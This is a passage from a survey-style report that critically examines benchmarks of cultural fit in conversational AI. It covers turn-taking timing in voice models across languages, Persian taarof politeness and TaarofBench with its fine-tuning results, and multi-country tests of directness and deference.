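| Changes of speaker per minute | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Average length of a turn | 4.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Backchannels per minute | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Share of time with both people talking | 21% | 10% |
| Changes of speaker that overlap | 50% | 48% |

The Japanese podcasters exchanged turns and made listening sounds much more often than the English-speaking ones, but were hardly more likely to overlap when one speaker took over from the other. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the software separated Japanese voices less cleanly than English ones. If traces of one voice remained in the other's channel, the count of simultaneous speech would be too high. Podcasts are also performances, and the two countries may favour different kinds of show. Still, a model trained on the Japanese recordings would probably learn to exchange turns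 and make listening sounds more often than one trained on the English recordings.

An assistant also has to cope with the user's listening sounds, or backchannels. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models kept talking after a user made a sound. Ideally, a model carries on through a backchannel and stops quickly for an interruption. PersonaPlex, an English model based on Moshi, talked for another 4.1 seconds after a backchannel and 2.1 seconds after an interruption. The difference was much smaller for the two Japanese models. J-Moshi continued for 2.5 and 2.4 seconds respectively, and LLM-jp-Moshi for 3.1 and 2.7. If Japanese users do make more listening sounds than English speakers, a model that cannot recognise them is a bigger nuisance in Japanese.

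The test counts any stretch of speech lasting 0.8 seconds or less as a backchannel, regardless of what is said. A user's "wait" or "no, Tuesday" may be that short, and the model then scores better for talking over her.

### What the benchmarks count as good timing

Most tests of full-duplex models report a take-over rate. *CounselPlex* (Kim, Godiva and Ro, 2026) defines this as the share of examples in which a model takes a full turn instead of staying silent or making only a backchannel. A high rate is good after the user has finished speaking but bad while the user is only pausing. Full-Duplex-Bench (Lin and colleagues, 2025) popularised the measure, and later tests have adapted it.

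Small changes in the definition of a take-over can greatly change the measured rate. Kim and colleagues report Full-Duplex-Bench results in which Moshi takes over in 98 percent of pauses from real conversations. In M3-DuplexBench the figure is only 25.5 percent, although both tests draw on the same collection of English video calls. Fukuda and colleagues explain that the older definition can count speech from before the pause as a take-over, while theirs counts only a response that starts during the pause or up to 0.4 seconds before it. A developer comparing a Japanese model on one test with an English model on the other could easily mistake a difference caused by the definitions for a cultural one.

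These tests also score a shorter delay after a finished turn as better, with no lower limit. PersonaPlex leads on Full-Duplex-Bench with an average delay of 0.07 seconds. In the ten-language study, Danish speakers took longer to respond than Japanese speakers, so the same rule would score the Danes as worse at conversation.

Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, built two French versions of Full-Duplex-Bench and, as a check, scored real people on them. One version uses Canadian French telephone calls from 1996, mostly between friends and relatives. The other uses European French calls about hotels and tourism, in which callers believed they were talking to a machine but a hidden person supplied the replies. The table compares the people in these recordings with PersonaPlex on the same clips.

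| Measure | People, Canadian calls | PersonaPlex, Canadian calls | People, hotel calls | PersonaPlex, hotel calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a pause | 19% | 45% | 4% | 23% |
| Takes over after a finished turn | 77% | 79% | 99% | 80% |
| Delay after a finished turn | 0.17 s | 0.88 s | 0.33 s | 1.13 s |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.59 s | 0.35 s | 2.15 s | 0.60 s |

People were better at staying silent during pauses but took more than a second longer to respond to an interruption, which lowered their benchmark scores. On the hotel calls, their responses to interruptions also scored lower for quality than those of a simple French voice system, at 2.8 out of 5 against 3.5. A language model assigned these quality scores, and their margins of error overlap. Soltani and Boulianne conclude that a model can improve its score by becoming less natural.

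The choice of clips favours a quick tempo too. For the test of finished turns, Soltani and Boulianne kept only exchanges in which the next person replied within a second, and gave priority to those with shorter gaps. This makes sense if the aim is to find clear examples, but it excludes any question that made someone think for two seconds before answering, so the score doesn't measure whether a model allows for such pauses.

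Fukuda and colleagues add a measure that avoids part of the problem. They compare the model's delay with the delay of the person who actually replied at that point in the recording, and average the size of the error. A version of Moshi with extra training replied after 0.58 seconds on average, and another English model, BayLing-Duplex, replied after 1.67 seconds. Moshi's average error was 1.47 seconds and BayLing-Duplex's was 1.42 seconds, so the faster model was no closer to human timing.

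### Judging a silence by what the speaker wants

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, go further and argue that the right delay depends on the speaker's intent. Their benchmark, TACT, contains 9,728 moments from English conversations, totalling 73 hours of audio. At least three people labelled each moment with one of six intents: wanting an immediate answer, inviting reflection, asking a rhetorical question, pausing while keeping the turn, inviting a backchannel, or giving up on a sentence.

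For each intent, the researchers worked out how people usually respond, including how often they don't respond at all. When a speaker wanted an immediate answer, silence was acceptable only 5 percent of the time. After a rhetorical question it was acceptable 85 percent of the time. A model's timing at a given moment then receives a score:

score = 1 − (1/W) ∫ w(t) · (H(t) − S(t))² dt

Here H(t) is the share of cases in which a person would have started to respond by time t. S(t) is 0 until the model starts to speak and 1 afterwards. The weight w(t) is larger at the times when people usually respond to that intent, and W is the total weight. The calculation runs from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it, so a well-timed "mhm" before the turn ends can score well. After a rhetorical question, H(t) never rises above 0.15, so if a model answers at once, S(t) stays far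 above H(t) for the whole five seconds. If the labels disagree, H(t) is a blend of the patterns for the likely intents.

The overall score combines this timing score with scores for response length and for talking over the speaker. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 did best of the 11 systems, scoring 0.47, while people scored 0.86. People replied within a second to 78 percent of the questions that called for an immediate answer, but to only 12 percent of those that invited reflection. Moshi replied within a second at least 95 percent of the time, even when the speaker had invited reflection. When a speaker wanted only a backchannel, people's responses lasted 1.1 seconds, while the models typically talked for 8.4 seconds.

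The choice of test changed which version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored better. With minimal thinking time, it replied after 0.31 seconds and came first under the older scoring. With more thinking time, it replied after 0.74 seconds and came seventh under the older scoring, but did better on TACT than the faster version. TACT's scores also matched human judges' opinions more closely, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.46 for the older measures.

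TACT improves on rewarding speed by replacing one correct tempo with six patterns, but all six were fitted to English recordings, so it still describes how English speakers respond. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this and have released the method so that others can refit it elsewhere. They would need new labels as well as new timings, because a two-second silence that an English-speaking annotator takes for reflection might strike someone in another community as a refusal.

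### Language, training data or culture

A model's timing can go wrong in another country because the language has different cues, the training recordings had an unusual tempo, or people there follow different interaction norms. Most studies do not separate these causes.

Inoue and colleagues provide some evidence about language. They trained their predictor on English, Mandarin or Japanese alone and tested each version on all three. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the pattern that followed. The English model's average loss was 2.39 on English, which corresponds to a probability of about 9 percent for the right pattern, and 3.40 on Mandarin, which corresponds to about 3 percent. Blind guessing among the 256 patterns would give 0.4 percent. A single model trained on all three languages did about as well on each as the model trained on that language alone.

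The English and Mandarin recordings were telephone conversations, while the Japanese ones were simulated travel-agency consultations over video. The Japanese speakers paused for longer within their turns, which Inoue and colleagues link to the formal setting and assigned roles. A developer who mistook those pauses for a general Japanese habit might build an assistant that responds too slowly for casual conversation in Japanese.

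Soltani and Boulianne, by contrast, found that English models kept roughly the same timing scores in French. The two results are compatible because Soltani and Boulianne used a much easier test. They added five seconds of silence to the end of each finished turn and checked whether the model replied, which it can do without recognising any French cue. Inoue and colleagues had models predict exactly who would speak when. An English model may therefore be able to detect that a French speaker has stopped, but not predict that she is about to stop.

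The evidence on training data is stronger, because researchers can change the data and keep the language fixed. Chen and colleagues trained Diffuplex with and without Fisher, a large collection of English telephone conversations that they describe as fast-paced. With Fisher, the model replied to a finished turn after 0.40 seconds instead of 0.54, and to an interruption after 0.24 instead of 0.69. But it took over in 67 percent of pauses in real conversations, compared with 43 percent without Fisher. They think fast conversations teach a model to treat any silence as a chance to speak. They did not compare Fisher with a slower collection of the same size, so something other than its pace could be responsible.

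Kim and colleagues moved a model in the other direction, towards longer waits. They trained PersonaPlex further on counselling conversations with synthetic voices, inserting random pauses of up to five seconds after the counsellor's turns. The resulting model, CounselPlex, took over in 21 percent of real pauses, compared with 66 percent for PersonaPlex, and its average delay after a finished turn rose from 0.07 to 0.99 seconds. That increase of 0.92 seconds, within one language, is twice the difference between the Japanese and Danish averages. CounselPlex also stopped making backchannels altogether, which is unusual for a counsellor.

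The Japanese models in M3-DuplexBench show how easily someone could mistake such effects for culture. Both are versions of Moshi with further training on Japanese speech, but on different recordings. In casual conversation, J-Moshi took over after 32 percent of finished turns and during 23 percent of pauses, while LLM-jp-Moshi took over after 84 percent of finished turns and during 69 percent of pauses. Neither distinguished well between a pause and a finished turn. The gaps between their takeover rates for the two were 9 and 15 percentage points respectively, compared with 48 to 70 points for the English models of the Moshi family.

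The apparent problem with Japanese depends on the test set-up. In those tests, the models heard the user's side of the earlier conversation and supplied their own replies, which might not fit what the user said next. When Fukuda and colleagues played only the current turn, LLM-jp-Moshi's difference was 68 points, slightly more than PersonaPlex's 62, while the original English Moshi's was under 3. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from how particular models handle conversation history, and is not evidence about how Japanese people talk.

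To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to compare communities that share a language, in the same kind of conversation. The two French collections share a language but differ in much else, including the kind of conversation. People replied after 0.17 seconds in the Canadian calls and 0.33 seconds in the European ones. The obvious explanation is that the Canadians were mostly calling friends and family, while the Europeans thought they were talking to a machine.

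In TACT, the best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, while human partners did about equally well with every group. The system might be misjudging Indian speakers' timing, or it might have more trouble understanding their accents. Shamsaie and Modarressi don't separate these explanations.

They also tested whether a system can adapt to one person. Each system received a description of the speaker's habits, such as how long he usually pauses, drawn from about 15 minutes of his other conversations. The researchers then replaced this with a description of someone with the opposite habits. The systems' timing changed by at most 0.024 on a measure where 0 means no change, while people's timing differed by 0.23 between the two kinds of speaker. So current systems would probably make little use of a note that a user is Danish, or even that this particular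 user pauses a lot.

### What users prefer

No published study seems to have tested which timing users from different cultures prefer in a voice assistant. Experiments show that timing affects users' reactions, but they provide little evidence of how this differs between places. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual characters that replied at different speeds. They were more willing to use the slowest version if it covered the delay with a filler, and only seven preferred no filler. In *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots* (2025), people rated conversations with a robot as smoother when it responded faster (6.1 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale), but their frustration with its speed did not differ significantly. *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a study of pacing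 in text chat, found that preferences varied widely between users and left cultural differences to future research.

Measurements of human conversation cannot by themselves show how a voice assistant should handle pauses, overlaps and listening sounds, because users may not want it to behave like a person. Expectations about how an AI system should treat its user are human-AI norms, and they can differ from the norms between people. For example, two friends who constantly talk over each other might both be annoyed by an assistant that joined in. People also adjust to machines. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld note that people soon fall back on simpler speech with a robot, which can hide how badly its timing suits them.

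Researchers could test this directly by giving people in Denmark and Japan the same assistant in their own languages and letting them adjust how long it waits before replying until the conversation feels natural, once for quick factual questions and once for a personal problem. Users would judge by local standards, which is useful here because a developer wants to know what feels natural to a Dane in Denmark. The answers would be in milliseconds, so researchers could compare the two countries without a rating scale.

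## Persian ritual politeness as a test of chatbots

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not want accepted and refuse things they may want. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell his passenger, "Be my guest this time." If she thanks him and leaves without paying, she has misunderstood. She is expected to insist on paying, and after some protest he will usually take the money.

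The same modesty can also offend. Suppose an employee in Iran brings a special tea from her own culture to a meeting and offers the chief executive some. If he declines, she may take it as disrespect. A rule such as "always refuse the first offer" would work in the taxi example but fail here, so people who practise taarof have to judge when to leave it out.

Many taarof phrases lower the speaker and raise the listener. A routine way to say goodbye or end a letter is to say one is ready to sacrifice oneself for the other person. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, no complete list of such phrases exists because speakers keep inventing them, and the same kind of language can express real devotion to a teacher or mere flattery.

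A value survey that asked how important hospitality is would probably miss all this.

### How TaarofBench works

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, September 2025) introduced TaarofBench, a benchmark that tests language models on taarof. Each scenario has six parts: the place, the user's role, the model's role, some background, what the user says, and the reply people expect under Persian custom. The model sees the first five and writes the next line of the conversation. In one scenario, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up to pour coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" By custom, the employee should decline at first.

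The researchers identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references and wrote scenarios based on them. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each scenario, changing the people or places but keeping the expected reply. Five native Persian speakers reviewed all 450 scenarios. The paper's main text gives the number of originals as 100, while its appendix gives 150. Only 150 is consistent with the total of 450, since each original has two variations.

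About 70 percent of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the other 30 percent it would be out of place. The scenarios cover 12 topics, including gifts, compliments, invitations and paying the bill. Taarof takes several turns, so the researchers approximated it by testing three stages. In 43.9 percent of cases, the model has to start the exchange. In 25.5 percent, it has to recognise a ritual phrase and respond suitably, for instance by politely refusing an invitation. In 30.6 percent, the user has started the ritual and the model has to continue it, for instance by insisting on paying.

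GPT-4 marked the replies as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It read the scenario, the reply and the expected behaviour, and answered yes or no to whether the reply met the expectation. It only had to compare texts, so it needed no knowledge of Iran. The researchers marked 50 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 47 of them (94 percent). This small check suggests that GPT-4 applied the expected behaviours properly, but it cannot show that those expectations are right.

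Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text. All five date from 2024 and are well behind current models. Nobody seems to have published TaarofBench results for newer ones.

### Polite foreigners

For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, 11 were heritage speakers (who typically learn a language from their family while living elsewhere), and 11 were not Iranian. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the expectation.

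| Who replied | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| The five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with taarof. Models and people alike did fairly well when directness was appropriate, since that takes no knowledge of Iran. The models did best with gifts and worst with requests and compliments. Gifts may have been easier because other cultures also have a custom of refusing a gift at first.

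An overall score conceals this weakness. Because of the 70/30 split,

overall score = 0.7 × score where taarof belongs + 0.3 × score where it does not

Llama 3 scored 54.8 percent overall and 41.7 percent on scenarios where taarof belongs. Those scenarios make up 70 percent of the test, so they contribute 0.7 × 41.7 = 29.2 points to the overall score. The other 30 percent contribute the remaining 25.6 points, which implies a score of about 85 percent (25.6 ÷ 0.3) on scenarios where taarof does not belong. Llama 3 therefore gets most of the first kind wrong and most of the second kind right, though a reader who saw only the overall score might think it gets either kind right about half the time. If the proportions were reversed, the same behavior would score about 72 percent.

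The same calculation does not work for DeepSeek V3. It had the highest overall score, 56.2 percent, but scored only 36.6 percent in scenarios where taarof is expected, so it would have needed about 102 percent on the rest. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, so the overall ranking of the models is not very reliable.

Native speakers missed the expected reply almost one time in five. Sadr and colleagues treat the native speakers' score as a ceiling, but some of the replies marked wrong may have been polite, because the answer key allows only one kind of reply to each scenario. In one scenario, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood. According to the key, the employee should avoid direct requests or not mention his dietary needs at first, but many polite Iranians would presumably mention the allergy.

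### Polite and wrong

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open-source classifier from Intel that sorts text into four grades of politeness. It rated 84.5 percent of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met the Persian expectation. At least 42.8 percent of the replies, the difference between the two figures, were therefore rated polite or somewhat polite but failed to meet the Persian expectation.

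In one such reply, a colleague offers to share his lunch, and the model thanks him warmly and says it would love some. In another, a fellow student praises the model's handwriting, and it explains that it has been practising a lot. Both replies are polite in English, but the first accepts the offer without first refusing, and the second does not play down the compliment. A developer who used the same politeness classifier for every country would see 84.5 percent and probably conclude that nothing was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns that a good score on a Western politeness rubric does not show that a model behaves appropriately everywhere.

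A model can also score well on TaarofBench for the wrong reasons. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in someone's gender. GPT-4o gave the expected reply in 43.6 percent of cases when the user played a woman and 30.9 percent when the user played a man. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 46.4 and 32.7 percent. Some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women, but in these scenarios the expected reply was the same for both.

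The models' explanations suggest that stereotypes account for part of the difference. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined on the grounds that Iranians do not consider it appropriate to share food, "especially given our genders". Taarof does require a refusal here, but the colleague was hoping for polite reluctance to take her food, not a lecture on propriety. Scoring only whether the model refused would count both replies as correct.

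### What the models already knew

All five models did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. In scenarios where taarof is expected, GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, DeepSeek V3 gained 32.0 (from 36.6 to 68.6 percent), and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. The two smaller models, Llama 3 and Dorna, gained only 12.8 and 11.0 points.

A translation adds no information about taarof, so the models must already have had much of what they needed and failed to use it in English. Native speakers scored 81.8 percent on the English version, so they evidently carried the custom over. This counts against the possibility that taarof applies only in Persian and that directness is the right choice in English, even between Iranians.

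Naming the country affected scores far less than changing the language. When the researchers deleted "in Iran" from the English scenarios, the scores of the three larger models barely changed, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. The larger models apparently gave much the same replies in English wherever the scene was set.

Models fail in a similar way at choosing units, which is much simpler than following manners. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations with clues to the user's country, sometimes Iran, and asked about the temperature, distance or price in a picture. The models could identify the country about 80 percent of the time after one clue, such as the name of a local shop, and almost always after two. But they often answered in the wrong units. When the researchers told them to work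 out the user's background before answering, the gap between identifying the country and using its units largely closed for the bigger models.

The same instruction might help with taarof, but units are an easier case because each country has one official temperature scale. With taarof, a model that has just generated a reminder about Iranian modesty might then wrongly refuse the employee's tea.

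The models' knowledge may also be closer to a habit than to an understanding of the custom. Persian text presumably contains many examples of people refusing tea, so a model that continues a Persian conversation in the usual way will often refuse too. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) provides some evidence for this from Persian grammar. Speakers show respect by using a plural pronoun for one person. In everyday speech, they sometimes add a second, rarer mismatch that also shows closeness. GPT-4, which is even older than the models in TaarofBench, produced the common form but not the rare one.

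Persian prompts bring out good manners, but the results so far from further training on Persian text are discouraging. Dorna, a Llama 3 model with such training, scored 40.7 percent on the English scenarios that call for taarof, a point below the model it came from. *TARAZ* (2026) tested fifteen models with short-answer questions about Persian culture, and the ones with Persian fine-tuning scored far below the others.

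*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven open models. On average, they answered 77 percent of factual questions about Iran correctly, but only 55 percent of questions that required them to apply a custom to a situation. The researchers also wrote pairs of statements about 81 customs and superstitions, including taarof, in which one statement followed the custom and the other broke it. Some models approved both of standing up when elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort.

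Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63 percent of the correct statements and rejected 73 percent of the violations, for an average accuracy of 68 percent. Dorna2, its Persian-trained version, accepted 91 percent and rejected 30 percent, for an average of about 60 percent. Dorna2 therefore differed mainly in accepting more statements of both kinds, though it was also modestly worse at telling them apart. All seven models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the study reveals little about the largest chatbots.

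### Teaching taarof to a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples. Sadr and colleagues tried two kinds on Llama 3. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and built 532 training examples from the other 345, keeping each original scenario and its variations in the same group. Some examples were already-marked replies from the five models. GPT-4 wrote the rest as pairs of good and bad replies, which the researchers filtered by hand.

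Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on scenarios paired with good replies, which makes those replies more probable. In the taxi scenario, the driver's offer would come with a reply like "No, I couldn't possibly. Please let me pay." The training includes no examples of replies to avoid.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, uses a good and a bad reply to the same scenario. The bad one might be "That's very kind, thank you so much!" Training widens the gap between the two by reducing this quantity:

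loss = −log σ(β × [log(G₁ ÷ G₀) − log(B₁ ÷ B₀)])

G₀ and G₁ are the probabilities of the good reply before training and now, and B₀ and B₁ are the same probabilities for the bad reply. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. Before training changes anything, both logarithms are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the good reply becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the bracket equals log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. Comparing good and bad replies is useful for taarof because the bad reply is often the one that an English speaker would call polite.

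The researchers also tried putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic, without training the model. The table gives the percentage of test replies that met the expectation.

| Test scenarios | Before | 12 examples in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taarof belongs | 37.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 79.5 |
| Taarof is out of place | 63.0 | not reported | 77.8 | 70.4 |
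| All | 43.8 | not reported | 63.8 | 77.1 |

DPO more than doubled Llama 3's score where taarof is appropriate, without making the model refuse everything. However, the second row's percentages come from only 27 scenarios (nine originals and their variations), and DPO's gain there amounts to two extra correct replies.

Supervised fine-tuning did barely better than the 12 examples. It scored 93.5 percent on the taarof scenarios used in training but 59.0 percent on new ones, so it seems to have memorized many of the replies. DPO shows no sign of memorization, since it scored lower on its training scenarios (68.4 percent) than on new ones. Part of DPO's advantage may come from differences in training settings, including the number of passes through the data, which was ten for one method and three for the other.

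Sadr and colleagues describe the DPO result as close to native level, but the model's 79.5 percent and the native speakers' 81.8 percent are not really comparable. The model had trained on replies that matched the answer key, while the native speakers had only their own sense of what to say. GPT-4 also wrote the variations and some of the training replies, and marked the results, so Llama 3 may partly have learned what GPT-4 accepts as taarof.

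Some of the successes look odd. In a scene at a cinema, a friend offers to buy the popcorn because the model's character paid last time. After DPO, the model insists on paying and says, "You're a guest in our home." After supervised fine-tuning, it responds to a nearly identical offer by saying that the turn to pay is its own, although the friend has just said the opposite. GPT-4 judged both replies successful. An Iranian friend would recognise the gesture but might feel that the reply ignored what they had said. Native speakers could settle how much the model improved by grading its replies from before and after training without knowing which were which.

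Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that a local interaction norm can serve as an alignment target if someone writes it down as examples of good and bad replies. The experiment used 532 such examples and a small open model. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) extends preference training to Arab customs, on topics from haggling to WhatsApp voice notes.

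### Is a documented custom still tacit?

Taarof as a whole is not a tacit norm, meaning one that people rarely notice or put into words. It has a name, and 15 references describe its rules. Gocheleishvili (2024) gives it a chapter, *Traveling in Iran, the Taãrof*, in a Persian textbook. Native speakers also discuss it in the Persian-language article *نگاهی به پاره یی از الگوهای رفتاری و فرهنگی ایرانیان* ("A look at some behavioural and cultural patterns of Iranians"), where they link it to humility, hospitality and religious teaching. One of them thinks it has lost its original meaning and deteriorated.

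Sadr and colleagues point out that Persian speakers learn taarof through years of immersion and correction, with little formal instruction. This is probably true of the finer judgements, such as how long to protest or whether the driver might mean it this time. An Iranian may know that she should refuse the coffee but be unable to explain how she knows a second refusal would be too much.

TaarofBench's answer key draws on written sources, so it mostly covers the parts of taarof that people have been able to describe. It is unlikely to include a habit such as the length of a pause. The models' low scores in English are therefore more worrying, because they failed on the part of Persian manners that is easiest to look up.

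Researchers could find out how much of taarof is tacit by giving the 30 written rules to people who know nothing about Iran and then testing them. In situations that call for taarof, native speakers scored about 40 points higher than non-Iranians. If the rules closed most of that gap, the benchmark would mainly be measuring knowledge that can be written down. If most of the gap remained, native speakers would be relying on something the rules leave out. The same experiment would work on a model.

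### One reply from a longer ritual

Taarof usually takes more than one exchange. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts only the third offer, which is the real one. A few TaarofBench scenarios include earlier rounds as background. In one, a guest has already turned down chocolate a couple of times because he is full, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." Under taarof, the guest should now take a piece out of respect, even if he does not plan to eat it. One non-Iranian participant instead refused again, answering, "Excuse me? I said no!"

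But the model always writes a single line, so the test doesn't cover what happens next. A passenger might insist on paying, hear the driver say once more that it is nothing, then thank him and leave. Her first reply would pass the test, but the driver would lose his fare. A guest who refuses every offer of food would also pass on the first round, but would go home hungry and leave the host puzzled. To get either case right, a model has to track how many rounds have passed and notice when the other person's tone changes.

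*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) describes a format that could capture this. A model tries to achieve a goal in a conversation of up to four turns with a character from a particular country, played by a larger model. The character should grant the goal only if the model follows local norms that have not been explained to it, and a judge then scores the whole conversation. Iran is not among the five countries, but four turns would leave room for three offers of tea. The same model plays the character and acts as judge, so native speakers would still need to check its judgments about when a refusal has gone on long enough.

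A longer conversation would still test how well a model plays an Iranian among Iranians, which is useful for writing dialogue or helping a traveller rehearse. The norms for how a chatbot should treat an Iranian user may differ. A chatbot has no fare to pay or chair to give up, and a user who thanks it may not want it to insist repeatedly that it did nothing. But it does need to recognise taarof from users. If it offers to finish a letter and the user replies that she would not want to trouble it, she may mean no, or she may be waiting for it to offer again.

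## Directness, insistence and deference in text conversation

TaarofBench covers one custom in one country, while two other benchmarks cover habits that vary across many countries, such as directness and deference. Directness is how openly a speaker states a wish, refusal or criticism. Deference is behavior that acknowledges another person's higher standing, age or authority. In Culturally-Aware Conversations, a model picks the reply that one person should give another. Cultural Compass also tests how the model treats its own user. Good manners toward the user can differ from good manners between the people in a conversation. For example, a student who wants help with a deferential email to her professor may still want the chatbot's blunt opinion of her draft.

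### Five replies to choose from

For *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) took advice from four professors who study culture and chose six situations in which people from different cultures tend to reply in different styles. Each situation has its own style scale, and the table gives an example of each.

| Scale | Example | Reply at one end | Reply at the other end |
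|---|---|---|---|
| Directness to indirectness | A man tells his neighbour about storm damage to their shared roof | Says the storm damaged the roof | Says he has heard the roof might be affected |
| Politeness to rudeness | A boss criticises an employee's slides | Suggests that less text might help | Calls the slides horribly cluttered |
| Insistence to yielding | A grandfather offers a child some pie | Insists on a slice right now | Says the child may have one |
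| Gratitude to expectation | Someone asks a friend to buy groceries | Says he would really appreciate it | Says she needs to do it |
| Pride to shame | A parent recalls a career setback | Talks of conquering it | Talks of suffering it |
| Self-disclosure to secrecy | A wife asks her husband if work is bothering him | Says he is stressed and scared | Says it is nothing serious |

Havaldar and colleagues created 48 conversations by pairing each of the six situations with each of eight relationships: husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, boss and employee, coworkers, friends, neighbours, and strangers. For each conversation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a scene, an opening line and five replies, for a total of 240 replies. The researchers checked every reply and edited about 30.

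Three people from each of eight countries (the United States, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, India, China, Japan and Korea) then chose the reply that best suited the culture they had grown up in. Like Peng and colleagues' scenarios, this avoids asking people to rate an abstract word such as "politeness", and it also allows for differences between relationships. The Nigerians, for example, favoured insistence when offering food or gifts in every relationship, while the Indians chose replies that expressed more gratitude at work than at home. However, the Indian result compares only six choices with nine, because three people each judged two workplace conversations and three family conversations on the gratitude scale.

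All the replies are in English, so a Japanese participant could not choose the verb forms and titles that express much of the deference in Japanese. Manners can also differ among speakers of the same language. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) describes research in which British students deferred to their lecturers' higher standing, while Australian students treated theirs as equals. A chatbot that has learned one of these habits may serve the other group less well.

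The five replies should convey the same message in different styles, but some do not. The man in the roof example knows about the damage, yet in the most indirect reply he says he is not certain. The husband is worried about the future, yet in the most secretive reply he denies that anything is seriously wrong. Someone who rejects these replies may be objecting to the dishonesty rather than the indirectness. If a developer used these replies as an alignment target for cultures that prefer indirectness, the assistant might learn to feign doubt.

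### What guessing would score

People from the same country often disagree about the best reply, so Havaldar and colleagues accept a range of answers. They number the replies from 1 to 5 and calculate

accepted range = mean ± 0.674 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the three people's choices spread around their mean. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean, so the formula is meant to capture the middle half of a country's opinions. The researchers then round the ends of this range to whole replies. In their example, 1.25 and 2.67 round to 1 and 3, so replies 1, 2 and 3 all count as correct.

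The researchers told each model the country, the scene, the two people's relationship and the opening line, and asked it to choose one of five replies. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The paper does not give a score for guessing, but if three of the five replies were correct in every conversation, a model that picked at random would score 60 percent. Of the paper's 40 results, 27 are below 60 percent.

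| Model | US | Netherlands | Nigeria | Mexico | China | Japan | Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 | 65 | 58 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 56 | 60 | 58 | 54 | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 73 | 54 | 67 | 56 | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60 | 56 | 60 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71 | 69 | 60 | 56 | 65 | 46 | 56 | 46 |
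| Average | 64 | 64 | 59 | 56 | 56 | 52 | 52 | 49 |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the models do best with Western norms. The models average 64 percent for the United States and the Netherlands, and 54 percent for the other six countries. The averages for China and Korea differ slightly from the published ones, which do not match the individual scores.

With only 48 conversations, luck has a large effect on scores. A model that guessed with a 60 percent chance of being right would usually score between 46 and 73 percent, and 39 of the 40 results fall in that range. If guessing does succeed 60 percent of the time, the benchmark provides almost no evidence that the models know anything about manners.

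The assumption is probably too harsh, because the number of correct replies depends on how much the three people agree. The table applies the formula to invented choices.

| Three people's choices | Accepted range | Correct replies | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 to 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 1.94 to 2.72 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 2, 2, 4 | 1.89 to 3.44 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 to 2.67 | 1, 2 and 3 | 60% |

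The scoring fits a bell curve to three people's choices. If they choose replies 2, 2 and 4, reply 3 counts as correct although nobody chose it, and reply 4 counts as wrong although one of the three did.

If the ranges usually covered two replies, guessing would score 40 percent, and every model would be above that in every country, though sometimes only just. The comparison between countries would also change if people agreed more in some countries than in others. Suppose that the ranges covered three replies in the United States and two in India. A standard way to allow for guessing is

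adjusted score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (100 − guessing score)

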